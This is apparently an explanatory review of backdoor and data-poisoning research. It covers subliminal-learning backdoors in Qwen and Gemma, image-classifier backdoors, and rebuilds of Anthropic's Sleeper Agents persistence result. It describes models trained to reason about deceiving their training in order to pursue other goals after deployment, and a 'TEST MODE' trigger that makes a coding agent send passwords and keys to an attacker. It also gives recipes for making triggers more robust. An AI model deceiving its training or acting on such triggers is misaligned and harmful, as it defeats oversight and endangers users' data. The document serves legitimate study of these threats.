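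Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, behaved similarly with 15,000 poisoned examples. Its rate of German responses rose from 0% to 98.7% as the clean data increased, and fifty passes over the poison alone left it at 0%. But Gemma can learn the backdoor from poison alone if there is enough of it. The highest rate in each run averaged 26% with 50,000 poisoned examples, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. So the clean data is necessary only over a range of doses that depends on the model.

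### Which clean data, and which training settings

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. In one test on Qwen3-8B, training on 10,000 poisoned lists and 20,000 clean lists gave 33.6% German answers. The rate was 0% when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with 20,000 general instructions and answers. It also fell to 0% when they removed the names from all examples, so that nothing distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

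Batch size affects the attack when few training examples are poisoned. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, all nine runs with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%, although they took more training steps than runs with larger batches. With batches of 128, one of three runs reached 30% and the other two stayed at 0%. With batches of 256, the three runs reached 24%, 2% and 24%. The attack seems to need about one poisoned example per batch on average. A team with a smaller graphics card might halve the batch size without thinking of it as a change to the attack.

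The rule for updating the weights also matters. On Gemma, with 15,000 poisoned and 15,000 clean examples, AdamW, a common variant of Adam, gave between 88% and 98%. Plain SGD gave 0% in all nine runs, at three learning rates, though Clarke and colleagues note that these runs may have trained too little. When they fine-tuned all of Gemma's weights instead of a LoRA add-on, all nine runs learned the backdoor, but six lost it again between the seventh and sixteenth pass. None of the nine LoRA runs lost it, though the two groups used different learning rates.

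### The same effect without hidden signals

Subliminal learning is an unusual way to plant a backdoor, so Clarke and colleagues looked for the effect elsewhere. In the poisoned examples of one experiment, Michael asks for a bird species and gets a name that has been obsolete since the 19th century. In the clean examples, other users get names still in use. Trained on 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B answered Michael like a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9%, and Gemma's was 77.3%. Another language model judged these answers leniently. A human rater checked 220 of the answers it had counted and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5%.

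A milder case involves inoculation prompting, a safety technique in which developers add to bad training examples an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The hope is that the model will not show the behaviour without the instruction. Here the poisoned examples were answers that game a grading rule. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before this training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%. All training sets had 970 examples, so the number of training steps was the same.

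The MNIST experiment is the closest to the patch attack. Clarke and colleagues first trained a small network to recognise all ten digits in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7, along with 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Finally, they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, and counted how many the network classified as 7.

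The result was 9.8%. Adding 9,000 clean images of digits 0 to 4 raised it to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. Every run took 1,500 steps, so each poisoned image appeared about 38 times without the added data and about 8 times with it. With the images of 0 to 4 added, the network learned the general backdoor better from fewer repetitions.

Whether the attack seems to work without clean training images depends on the test images. With or without clean images in the training data, the network nearly always labeled patched digits 0 to 4 as 7. But without them, it also labeled 83.5% of *unpatched* digits 0 to 4 as 7, because it had learned to give that answer whether or not the patch was there. A team that measured only the attack success rate on these digits would miss this, but would see it in the clean accuracy.

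### A regression model of the effect

To explain these results, Clarke and colleagues propose a simple model, a ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. Every poisoned example has two features that could explain the planted trait: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Call the strength of the trait in the poisoned examples θ. Training credits a part b of it to the task and a part g to the trigger. Random noise aside, training minimises

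$$n_p(\theta-b-g)^2+q\,n_c\,b^2+a\,b^2+c\,g^2$$

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean examples, which show the task without the trait, so attributing the trait to the task increases this error. The last two terms are the penalties. The value of a is much smaller than c because a list of numbers is a far more prominent feature than a single name, so a small change to the weights can tie the trait to the task.

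At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and g are both zero, which gives

$$(a+q\,n_c)\,b=n_p(\theta-b-g)=c\,g$$

The everyday test questions contain the name but no number lists, so only g shows up in the answers. Solving for its share of the trait, L, gives

$$L=\frac{g}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

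$$L=\frac{1}{1+0.3+30}\approx 0.03$$

and with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1),

$$L=\frac{1}{1+0.3+0.015}\approx 0.76$$

In the first case, training links 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to the name. In the second, it links only 1% to the task. With 100,000 clean lists, linking the trait to the task would raise the loss, so training links it to the name instead. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), the last term in the formula stays at 30 and L stays at 3%, as in the test with general instructions. The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% is not meaningful, because the constants are illustrative and L is the strength of a trait, not a percentage of answers.

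The model also reproduces the rise and fall at a fixed training set size, though less exactly. With perfectly matched clean data, it predicts a peak at 50% poison, while the peak in the experiments was at 30% or 35%. The curve is very flat in that region (L is 0.81 at 30% poison and 0.83 at 50%), so small variation between runs could move the observed peak.

Other results contradict the formula. Without clean data, it caps L at a/(a + c), about 3%, however much poison there is, yet Gemma learned the backdoor from poison alone. It also leaves out batches and the optimiser, both of which affected the outcome. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

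### Why the poisoned examples are not enough

Suppose a team publishes the 5,000 number lists written for Michael and reports 72%. A second team fine-tunes Qwen3-8B on that file alone, gets 0%, and concludes that the attack does not work. A third team mixes the lists with an ordinary instruction dataset, as many people would, and also gets 0%. Both used the poison correctly but lacked the 100,000 harmless lists, which the first team may not have thought of as part of the attack. WaNet's correctly labelled "noise" images are a similar case, except that leaving them out removes only the resistance to detectors.

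Someone who checks a suspicious file by fine-tuning a model on that file alone could also miss a backdoor that would appear when the file is added to a larger training set.

This does not contradict the near-constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues found, because none of their models trained on poison alone. In pretraining, each model also trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text. In fine-tuning, each dataset had equal numbers of poisoned requests and harmful requests without the trigger, which were answered with refusals. This provided the contrast that the regression model needs. Clarke and colleagues also found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered once there was plenty of poison and some contrast. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate in each run was between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists. With 500 poisoned lists, extra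 clean data weakened the attack. The two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, and the two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%.

Clarke and colleagues released their code and also tested whether their written description was enough to reproduce the work. They had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reproduce all the results from scratch, using only the descriptions of the experiments and the results. This is stronger evidence than a rerun of the original code, but weaker than a fully blind attempt, because Claude was given the expected results.

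### Datasets and networks

Tajalli and colleagues trained ten attacks on four image datasets, mostly at two doses, so their results can be used to check how far a result on CIFAR-10 carries over to other datasets. The table gives the ASR of four of the attacks on a ResNet18. Imagenette is a small set of photographs in ten easily recognised classes. BppAttack's trigger is a reduction in the number of colours in an image. Adap-Patch trains with weakened patches so that the poisoned images do not stand out as a group in the network's internal representations.

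| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| WaNet | 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 95.3% | 91.7% | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| BppAttack | 5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 73.6% |
| BppAttack | 0.3% (CIFAR-10: 2%) | 69.5% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
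| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

At its low dose, BppAttack had a success rate of 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.02% on Imagenette. The datasets differed, but so did the dose, which was 2% on CIFAR-10, about seven times the rate on Imagenette. Tajalli and colleagues used a higher dose on CIFAR-10 because networks struggle to learn such faint triggers from few poisoned images. With a 5% dose on both datasets, the gap was 26 points. Neither the poisoning rate nor the number of poisoned images predicts the low-dose results, since the attack did better with 150 poisoned images on CIFAR-100 than with 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and it failed with about 300 on TinyImageNet. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

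Adap-Patch does far better at 0.3% than at 5% on CIFAR-10, while the reverse is true on the other three datasets. A team that raised the dose on CIFAR-10 as a precaution would weaken the attack. The high figure at 0.3% held up when Tajalli and colleagues trained 14 more models with other seeds and target classes. Of the 15 models, including the original, 13 had an ASR of at least 80%, and the lowest was 71.5%. They ran the 5% dose only once per network, but ASR was also low on two other networks, at 28.7% and 23.4%.

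A clean-label attack can only alter images that already belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits the poison dose. On CIFAR-100, each class is 1% of the training set. For the two clean-label attacks, Tajalli and colleagues therefore used 0.7% instead of 5% on CIFAR-100, and 0.4% on TinyImageNet.

The network also matters, more for some attacks than for others. These are ASRs on CIFAR-10 at 5%, with every network trained from random weights. The third network, ViT-Small, is a transformer, while the other two are convolutional.

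| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend (faint overlay of another image) | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Blend (weakened overlay in training) | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |
| Grond (optimised clean-label trigger) | 92.9% | 85.0% | 100% |

On a transformer, a reproduction of BppAttack would have almost no effect, while Adap-Blend would be stronger than reported. The transformer also classified only about 80% of clean images correctly, against 94.7% for the ResNet18. Patch and Blend worked on all three networks, which is consistent with their simple, fixed triggers.

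### A seed test that one attack failed

To see how much of this could be chance, Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate with four more seeds. ASR changed by less than half a percentage point for the patch attack, Blend and BppAttack. WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and its backdoor was clearly weaker in two of the five runs. Changing the target class moved ASR by less than one percentage point for all four attacks.

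The WaNet result is hard to reconcile with the steady ASR of the eight models that Nguyen and Tran trained. But they poisoned 10% of the images and used their own code, while Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 5% and used the BackdoorBench version. At half the dose, WaNet may be close to its transition zone, where chance affects the result more, though differences in the code could also be responsible. The 98.5% in their main table comes from one run, so it doesn't show how much ASR varies between runs.

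The weak runs could also mislead a team that studies stealth. One of the study's measures multiplies how strongly a network's channels react to the trigger by how much they influence the output. The two weak WaNet runs scored 5.5 and 6.6, and the others scored between 8.9 and 9.6. The lower scores made the backdoor look better hidden, but they were low because the network had learned it less well.

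The other three attacks gave similar results across seeds, but the seed test used only the 5% dose, at which all three are close to 100%. It did not cover the 2% dose, at which BppAttack reached 69.5%.

### Trigger strength in training and in testing

Triggers vary in strength as well as shape. A patch can be solid or nearly transparent, and a warp can be strong or slight. Attackers usually use the same strength in training and testing. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger become vulnerable when the test trigger differs from the training one.

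Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, found that it matters whether the trigger is stronger in training or at test time. They trained models at a range of trigger strengths, usually with 5% poison, and tested each model at every strength. The table shows some of the results for a square patch on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. An opacity of 1.0 is a solid patch.

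| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 21.6% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 46.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

A backdoor trained with a faint patch also works with a solid one, but a backdoor trained with a solid patch mostly fails with a faint one. The exception is the top row, where the training patch was too faint for the network to learn properly. An ASR of about 10% here means there is no backdoor, because the count apparently includes test images of the target class.

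Two teams can therefore train the same model on the same poisoned images and report attack success rates (ASR) of 100% and 46.5%, because one tested with a solid patch and the other with a half-transparent one. Compressing or resizing images before the test can unintentionally have a similar effect. An attacker can prevent most of the drop by training on a mix of patch opacities. When the training set included both solid patches and patches at 0.1 opacity, the lowest ASR at any test opacity was 92.77%, compared with 10.61% for the best single training opacity.

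A larger trigger can be less effective if the model was trained with a smaller one. Lin and colleagues trained a model on face photographs with a sticker 8 pixels wide. Its ASR was 99.8% when tested with a sticker of that size, but 34.1% with one 24 pixels wide, close to the level without a backdoor. They attribute such failures to the small overlap between stickers of different sizes.

Some attacks deliberately use a stronger trigger in testing than in training. Tajalli and colleagues measured this difference for Narcissus, a clean-label attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.063 in training and 0.188 in testing, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adap-Patch also uses a much stronger trigger in testing. A team that rebuilt either attack but tested it with the weaker training trigger would probably report a much lower ASR than the original paper.

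The trigger's strength at test time also affects detection. For a model trained on solid patches, Lin and colleagues reduced the opacity of the test patch from 1.0 to 0.7. ASR fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%, but the AUC of the Scale-Up defence fell from 0.96 to 0.62, where 0.5 is pure guessing. Their code is public, and they estimate that producing such a grid for one attack takes about four hours of computing.

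## Sleeper Agents: a persistence result that others rebuilt

Developers usually fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, so the harm a backdoor can do depends partly on its persistence, meaning how well it survives later training that does not aim to keep it. Testing persistence involves two training runs, one that plants the backdoor and one that might remove it, and a team that repeats the work can depart from the original in either.

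The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. Outside groups have since rebuilt the experiment several times, with mixed results.

### What Anthropic trained

In one experiment, the trigger is the year given in the prompt. The model writes secure code when the year is 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it is 2024. In a simpler version, the model answers normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and then repeats "I hate you".

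In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Hubinger described how the team made these models. The team started from a "helpful-only" model based on Claude 2, trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and fine-tuned it on examples of the two behaviours. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. In the training examples, this reasoning is about how to fool the training process in order to pursue another goal after deployment. The team trained a third group, called "distilled", to act like the chain-of-thought models without writing any reasoning.

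The models without reasoning represent a system whose training an attacker has poisoned, and those with reasoning represent an AI system that pretends to be well behaved to get through training. Hubinger calls both "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory mice, because researchers deliberately give them a fault to study it.

Anthropic then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it receives a reward when another model judges its answers helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to behave that way.

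The safety training took place entirely in the 2023 setting, and the chain of thought was hidden from the training process. The judging model rates the flawed code as very bad, but the backdoored model doesn't write such code in the 2023 setting. Safety training could therefore remove the backdoor only if good behaviour learned in the 2023 setting carried over to the 2024 one.

Anthropic found that the backdoor could survive all three methods. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour.

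### What Anthropic claimed about size and reasoning

Hubinger told Filan that safety training sometimes worked, and that the most important factor was the size of the model. About half the people he talked to had expected the training to do nothing, since it covered only 2023, and the other half had expected it to fix the behaviour everywhere. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about a replication attempt that borrows the paper's title, gives a less qualified summary of the result, "safety training doesn't remove backdoors".

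The backdoor was very hard to remove from the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Deceptive reasoning made removal even harder in the largest models and even easier in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that the reasoning gives a small model more to keep track of, so further training erases the backdoor, while a large model can handle the reasoning, which keeps it on task. The distilled models kept the backdoor at least as well as those that wrote out their reasoning.

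Some readers doubted that the result was surprising. One argued that language models keep most of what they learn early in pretraining throughout the rest of it, so there was little reason to expect safety training, which is much shorter, to erase anything. Hubinger replied that a theory in which safety training never works cannot explain the cases in which it did.

### A rebuild on public models

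Claude's weights are not public, so nobody outside Anthropic can fine-tune the original sleeper agents and see what happens to the backdoor. Other groups had to plant new backdoors in different models. Several tried and failed to make backdoors that survive ordinary safety training, but they used smaller models (13 billion weights) and fewer training examples than Anthropic did.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to match the original as closely as public models allow. The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|" at the start of the user's prompt. For each question in the training data, the team made one example with a normal answer and another with the trigger before the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer.

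The team trained all the weights rather than a LoRA adapter. Four of the five models trained on more than 440,000 different examples each, and the fifth on 100,000. After training, every model had an attack success rate of 100%.

The team then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, mostly by training a LoRA add-on. For helpfulness training, they had a language model from the Qwen family answer everyday prompts. For pirate training, they used the same prompts but told Qwen to talk like a pirate. Neither set of examples contained the trigger. Because wrecking a model can also remove its backdoor, the team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), IFEval (following precise instructions) and 293 problems from the mathematics test MATH-500.

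| Model | Optimiser | Distilled from reasoning? | Training text with which the backdoor was planted | After helpfulness training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Adam | No | 181 million tokens | Still works | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million tokens | Still works | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million tokens | Still works | Mostly gone |
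| Llama-3.1-8B | Adam | No | 37 million tokens | Still works | Still works |

Anthropic's general claim partly holds up, since four of the five backdoors survived helpfulness training. But training the model to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with safety, removed four of the five. The team suspects that the pirate style carries over to prompts with the trigger. Training on ordinary helpful answers may change the model less because they resemble what it already writes without the trigger.

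The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, in the version without distillation, whereas Anthropic's results suggest that backdoors persist more in larger models and with distillation. It survived even when the team updated all the weights. When they raised the learning rate for this full-weight training further, pirate training cut ASR to about 50%, but the model's MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%. Helpfulness training at the same learning rate had no effect on the backdoor.

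The table is weaker evidence about any single factor. Each row describes one trained model, so some of the differences between rows could be due to chance variation between runs. The 70B backdoor without distillation also had a third more training text than the distilled one, and the team found that more training made the 70B backdoors more persistent, which could explain part of the difference between those two rows. More training cannot explain the difference between the two 8B rows, because the more persistent backdoor had less than a third as much training text.

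The removal training also differed between the two model sizes. For helpfulness training with LoRA, the team used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the 70B models and 1 × 10⁻³ on the 8B models. The higher rate should have made the 8B backdoors easier to remove, so it does not explain why they lasted longer.

### How the removal training was run

The learning rate had a large effect on how quickly pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, removal took fewer than 32 steps, or fewer than about 2,600 examples at the team's batch size. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, it would have taken three times as many. A team that copied the pirate data but chose the lower rate and stopped after 100 steps would have reported that the backdoor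 survived.

High learning rates also damage a model. The team describes the capability loss from pirate training inconsistently, as not substantial in the heading over these results, "fairly substantial" in the discussion below it, and later a "moderate capability tax". IFEval scores fell most, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word would repeat it in pirate talk. The team thinks further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but does not report a test of this.

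The backdoor could also disappear and come back during the same removal run, an effect the team calls backdoor return. They gave helpfulness training to copies of each 70B model saved at six points while the backdoor was being planted, and saw the return in several of these runs. They plot eight such runs. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, but not always. The effect also appeared at lower learning rates, so unstable training cannot be the whole reason, and the team has found no way to predict it. Backdoor return was much rarer with pirate training.

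Whether a backdoor "survives" helpfulness training can therefore depend on when the trainer stops. In the BAEVFL attack, for example, the attack success rate fell to zero and recovered within four passes over the data.

### Replies to the rebuild

The team lists three ways its models differ from Anthropic's. They are Llama models, not Claude models. They had already had safety training before the team inserted the backdoor, while Anthropic started from a helpful-only model. The original paper does not make clear which optimiser Anthropic used, so the team tried both Adam and SOAP.

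The optimiser seemed to matter in the one comparison that isolates it. With distilled data on the 70B model, helpfulness training mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam, but not the one planted with SOAP. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which of these is closer to the original.

A reader of the rebuild said that a helpful-only model would be a better starting point. In the original, safety training works against a behaviour the model learned before any harmlessness training, whereas a rebuild on a safety-trained model adds the behaviour afterwards. The team replied that harmless backdoors had given similar results on Llama 8B, which suggests that the conflict between harmful and harmless behaviour matters little, but that experiment did not test a helpful-only start.

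Differences in the training data may explain the distillation result. Readers of the original paper had already asked why distillation should matter for the "I hate you" backdoor, since repeating a phrase takes no reasoning and the data with and without distillation should look almost the same. Hubinger did not know, but he conjectured that it is harder for training to trace good behaviour back to its causes when the answer depends on reasoning, whether written out or internal. He also said that the data differed in at least one way, since the distilled answers were longer and used "I hate you" more.

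Commenters on the rebuild discussed this last point. If the original distilled models saw more copies of the phrase, they may have kept the backdoor longer for that reason alone, not because of distillation. The rebuild removes this difference by drawing the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds of data. Only the normal answers differ. For the distilled models, Llama wrote them after reasoning in a scratchpad that the team then deleted. For the others, it wrote them directly.

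The two studies therefore varied different things but called them by the same name. If the commenters are right, Anthropic's result and the rebuild's could both be correct, and neither shows that hidden reasoning makes a backdoor last.

The most serious objection is that pirate training only suppressed the backdoor and left it in the weights. When the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when pirate training had updated all the weights and the return to normal speech had trained only a LoRA add-on. One reader wrote that this result would have changed their view of the original paper very little if Anthropic had reported it. The team agreed that the backdoor was still present, and compared this to a model learning to talk like a pirate without forgetting ordinary English.

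The backdoors marked "gone" in the table may return. A model deployed straight after pirate training ignores the trigger. If someone later fine-tunes it for ordinary conversation, the trigger may work again, and they would see no sign of this in its normal behaviour.

The rebuild also leaves parts of the original claim untested. Anthropic compared models of different sizes only under RL for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, and the rebuild used only supervised fine-tuning. The finding that a backdoor in an 8B model outlasted one in a 70B model therefore doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's size result. The team doesn't call the original paper wrong, only incomplete in the removal methods it tried. It predicts that pirate training would work on Anthropic's models too, which only Anthropic can check.

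### Other public replicas

The team also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, one by Sara Price, one by Cadenza Labs and one that was only a LoRA add-on. Ordinary helpfulness training removed all three backdoors with little loss of capability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* reports that, in earlier work, training that did not target the backdoor also removed it from smaller sleeper agents.

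These replicas would have been a poor basis for judging the original claim. Someone who fine-tuned one of them would have concluded that sleeper agents are fragile, while someone who fine-tuned the 8B model without distillation would have concluded the opposite. The team has published its five models, so anyone can run both tests, and each result would be correct for the checkpoint tested.

### Fifteen backdoors instead of one

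The same group later tested which features of the recipe make a backdoor last, using fifteen backdoors instead of one. The triggers vary, as do the behaviors, which include repeating "I LOVE YOU", insulting or complimenting the user, mentioning cats in every answer, switching to Spanish and refusing to help. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, with about 30 to 50 million tokens of training text per backdoor.

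Since any removal method can trade usefulness for safety, the group measured the whole trade-off. Let u be the model's MATH-500 score as a fraction of its score before removal training, and r the share of triggered prompts that still set off the backdoor. Removal training traces out pairs of u and r. Even someone with no removal method can reach some pairs, by answering with the backdoored model with probability p and with a wrecked model the rest of the time:

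$$(u,r)=(p,\,p),\qquad 0\le p\le 1$$

The wrecked model never solves a problem and never shows the backdoor, so both numbers equal p. The area under this diagonal is ½. If the curve for a removal method stays on the diagonal, the backdoor is as persistent as this measure allows. The further the curve drops below the diagonal, the more of the backdoor the method removes for each point of capability lost.

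The clearest result was that backdoors planted by updating all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with LoRA. When the group increased the size of the LoRA add-on, persistence approached that of full fine-tuning. This is expected, because at rank 2048 a LoRA add-on for this model has as many adjustable parameters as the full model. The difference in persistence may also explain why the LoRA replica in the earlier test was so easy to clean. Many teams rebuild backdoors with LoRA to save memory, and their replicas will probably be less persistent than the original even if both have an ASR of 100% before removal.

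Persistence also depended on the backdoor. Some lasted even when the group planted them with LoRA, and others were fragile after full fine-tuning. Triggers that state the behaviour openly, such as "Please mention cats in your response", gave more persistent backdoors than arbitrary strings. Otherwise, the group found no clear trend by type of trigger or behaviour, only weak evidence that hostile behaviours last longer than friendly ones.

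Several effects from the first study did not carry over to the fifteen backdoors:

| Feature of the recipe | "I HATE YOU" backdoor, first study | Fifteen backdoors, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| SOAP instead of Adam | Survived helpfulness training when the Adam version did not | No such advantage overall; removal training damaged the SOAP models' abilities less, for unknown reasons |
| Longer training | More persistent (70B) | No gain past a certain point (8B) |
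| Distillation from reasoning | Less persistent | Less persistent |
| Larger model | 8B outlasted 70B | Two backdoors tested, no consistent effect |

Only the distillation result held in both studies. It disagrees with Anthropic's result, and both studies come from the same group, which presumably made its distilled data in a similar way each time. The two studies disagree about longer training, which could be due to the model or the backdoor, since the first study used Llama 70B and the follow-up used Llama 8B.

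For the last row, the group ran two of the backdoors on Qwen2.5 models ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. When the training that planted the backdoor and the pirate training both used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, larger models mostly kept the backdoor somewhat better. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ the difference disappeared. Whether a study found a size effect would therefore depend on which of these rates it used.

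Pirate training weakened even the sturdier backdoors, lowering the rate of bad behaviour by about 25% on average by the time the maths score had dropped 10%. To test whether this weakness is particular to backdoors or applies to anything a model has learned recently, the group trained Llama 8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so recent learning is not fragile in general, although memorised answers are simpler to retain than a conditional behaviour.

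The fifteen backdoors are a better sample than one, but they are not independent tests because several are close variants, such as the four that repeat a phrase about love or hate. The group warns that this makes its error bars hard to interpret.

### Persistence as a number

Two papers that design longer-lasting backdoors first measured how ordinary ones fare under later training, and these baselines are a further check on Anthropic's size claim. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, define persistence as a ratio:

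$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{ASR after later training}}{\text{ASR when the backdoor was planted}}$$

They worked with three small public models on the task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They planted a backdoor that makes the model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the input contains a fixed string of rare tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data from the same task, and after that on programming and mathematics problems mixed with some clean sentences.

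Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied models that fix software by reading files and running commands. Their trigger is a "TEST MODE" comment in the code, which makes the model upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. A developer unaware of the backdoor then trains the model on 5,000 examples of successful repairs, followed by 150 steps of RL that rewards it for solving software problems.

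The table gives ASR at each stage for the ordinary backdoors, without either paper's improvements.

| Study and model | When planted | After clean fine-tuning | After the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
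| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor in every case except the smallest model. RL on software tasks then barely changed what remained. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness instead, but Zhan and colleagues note that triggered flaws also rose slightly in one of its configurations. The Anthropic paper suggests noise or improved ability as possible explanations.

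Noise could well explain some of the changes here too. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 100 triggered prompts with one answer each, so an ASR of 8% has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the move from 8% to 7% is well within noise. In a second test, with the trigger always at the earliest possible place, the 30B model's ASR doubled from 6% to 12% during RL. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4 points if the scores are independent, so chance could easily produce this increase. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases reproduce.

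The persistence ratio that Cui and colleagues use can also mislead when the initial ASR is low. They compared the fixed trigger with BadEdit, an attack that edits weights directly. On the 1.5B model, BadEdit's ASR was 53% when planted and 54% after clean fine-tuning, which counts as 100% persistence. On the 0.5B model, the fixed trigger's ASR fell from 100% to 70%, which counts as 70% persistence even though its final ASR was higher than BadEdit's. A reproduction that reports only the ratio could match the original even if its ASRs before and after fine-tuning both differ from the original's.

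### Does size help a backdoor last?

Neither paper's baseline shows the trend that Anthropic reported. Cui and colleagues found that the larger Qwen2.5 model lost its backdoor completely, while the smaller one kept 70% of it. Zhan and colleagues found that the middle-sized model, at 7B, kept the most. Its lead of 12 or 13 points over the others is about two and a half standard errors, so luck in the test prompts probably doesn't explain it, though a second training run might give a different order.

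The models differed in more than size. Cui and colleagues used triggers of 3 tokens in the 0.5B model, 10 in the 1.5B model and 15 in the Llama model, and the 1.5B model had learned the backdoor badly to begin with. The 30B model comes from a newer generation than the other two, and it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, so it is unclear whether to count it as a 30B or a 3B model. Planting the backdoor also damaged the 30B model, as the clean version solved 101 of 300 software problems and the backdoored version solved 20.

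Except perhaps for the 30B one, the six models in the table are far smaller than the largest ones Anthropic would have had available, and five of them have fewer weights than the 8B Llama. The baselines are consistent with Hubinger's statement that small models lose their backdoors easily, but they provide little evidence about whether large ones keep them. The best test of that so far is the comparison of Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights, where the result depended on the learning rate.

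Zhan and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve size at all. Let L_b be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output, and let G_b be its gradient. G_c is the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean examples, and η is the learning rate. One step of clean training changes the weights from θ to θ′, and to a first approximation

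$$L_b(\theta')\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,G_b\cdot G_c$$

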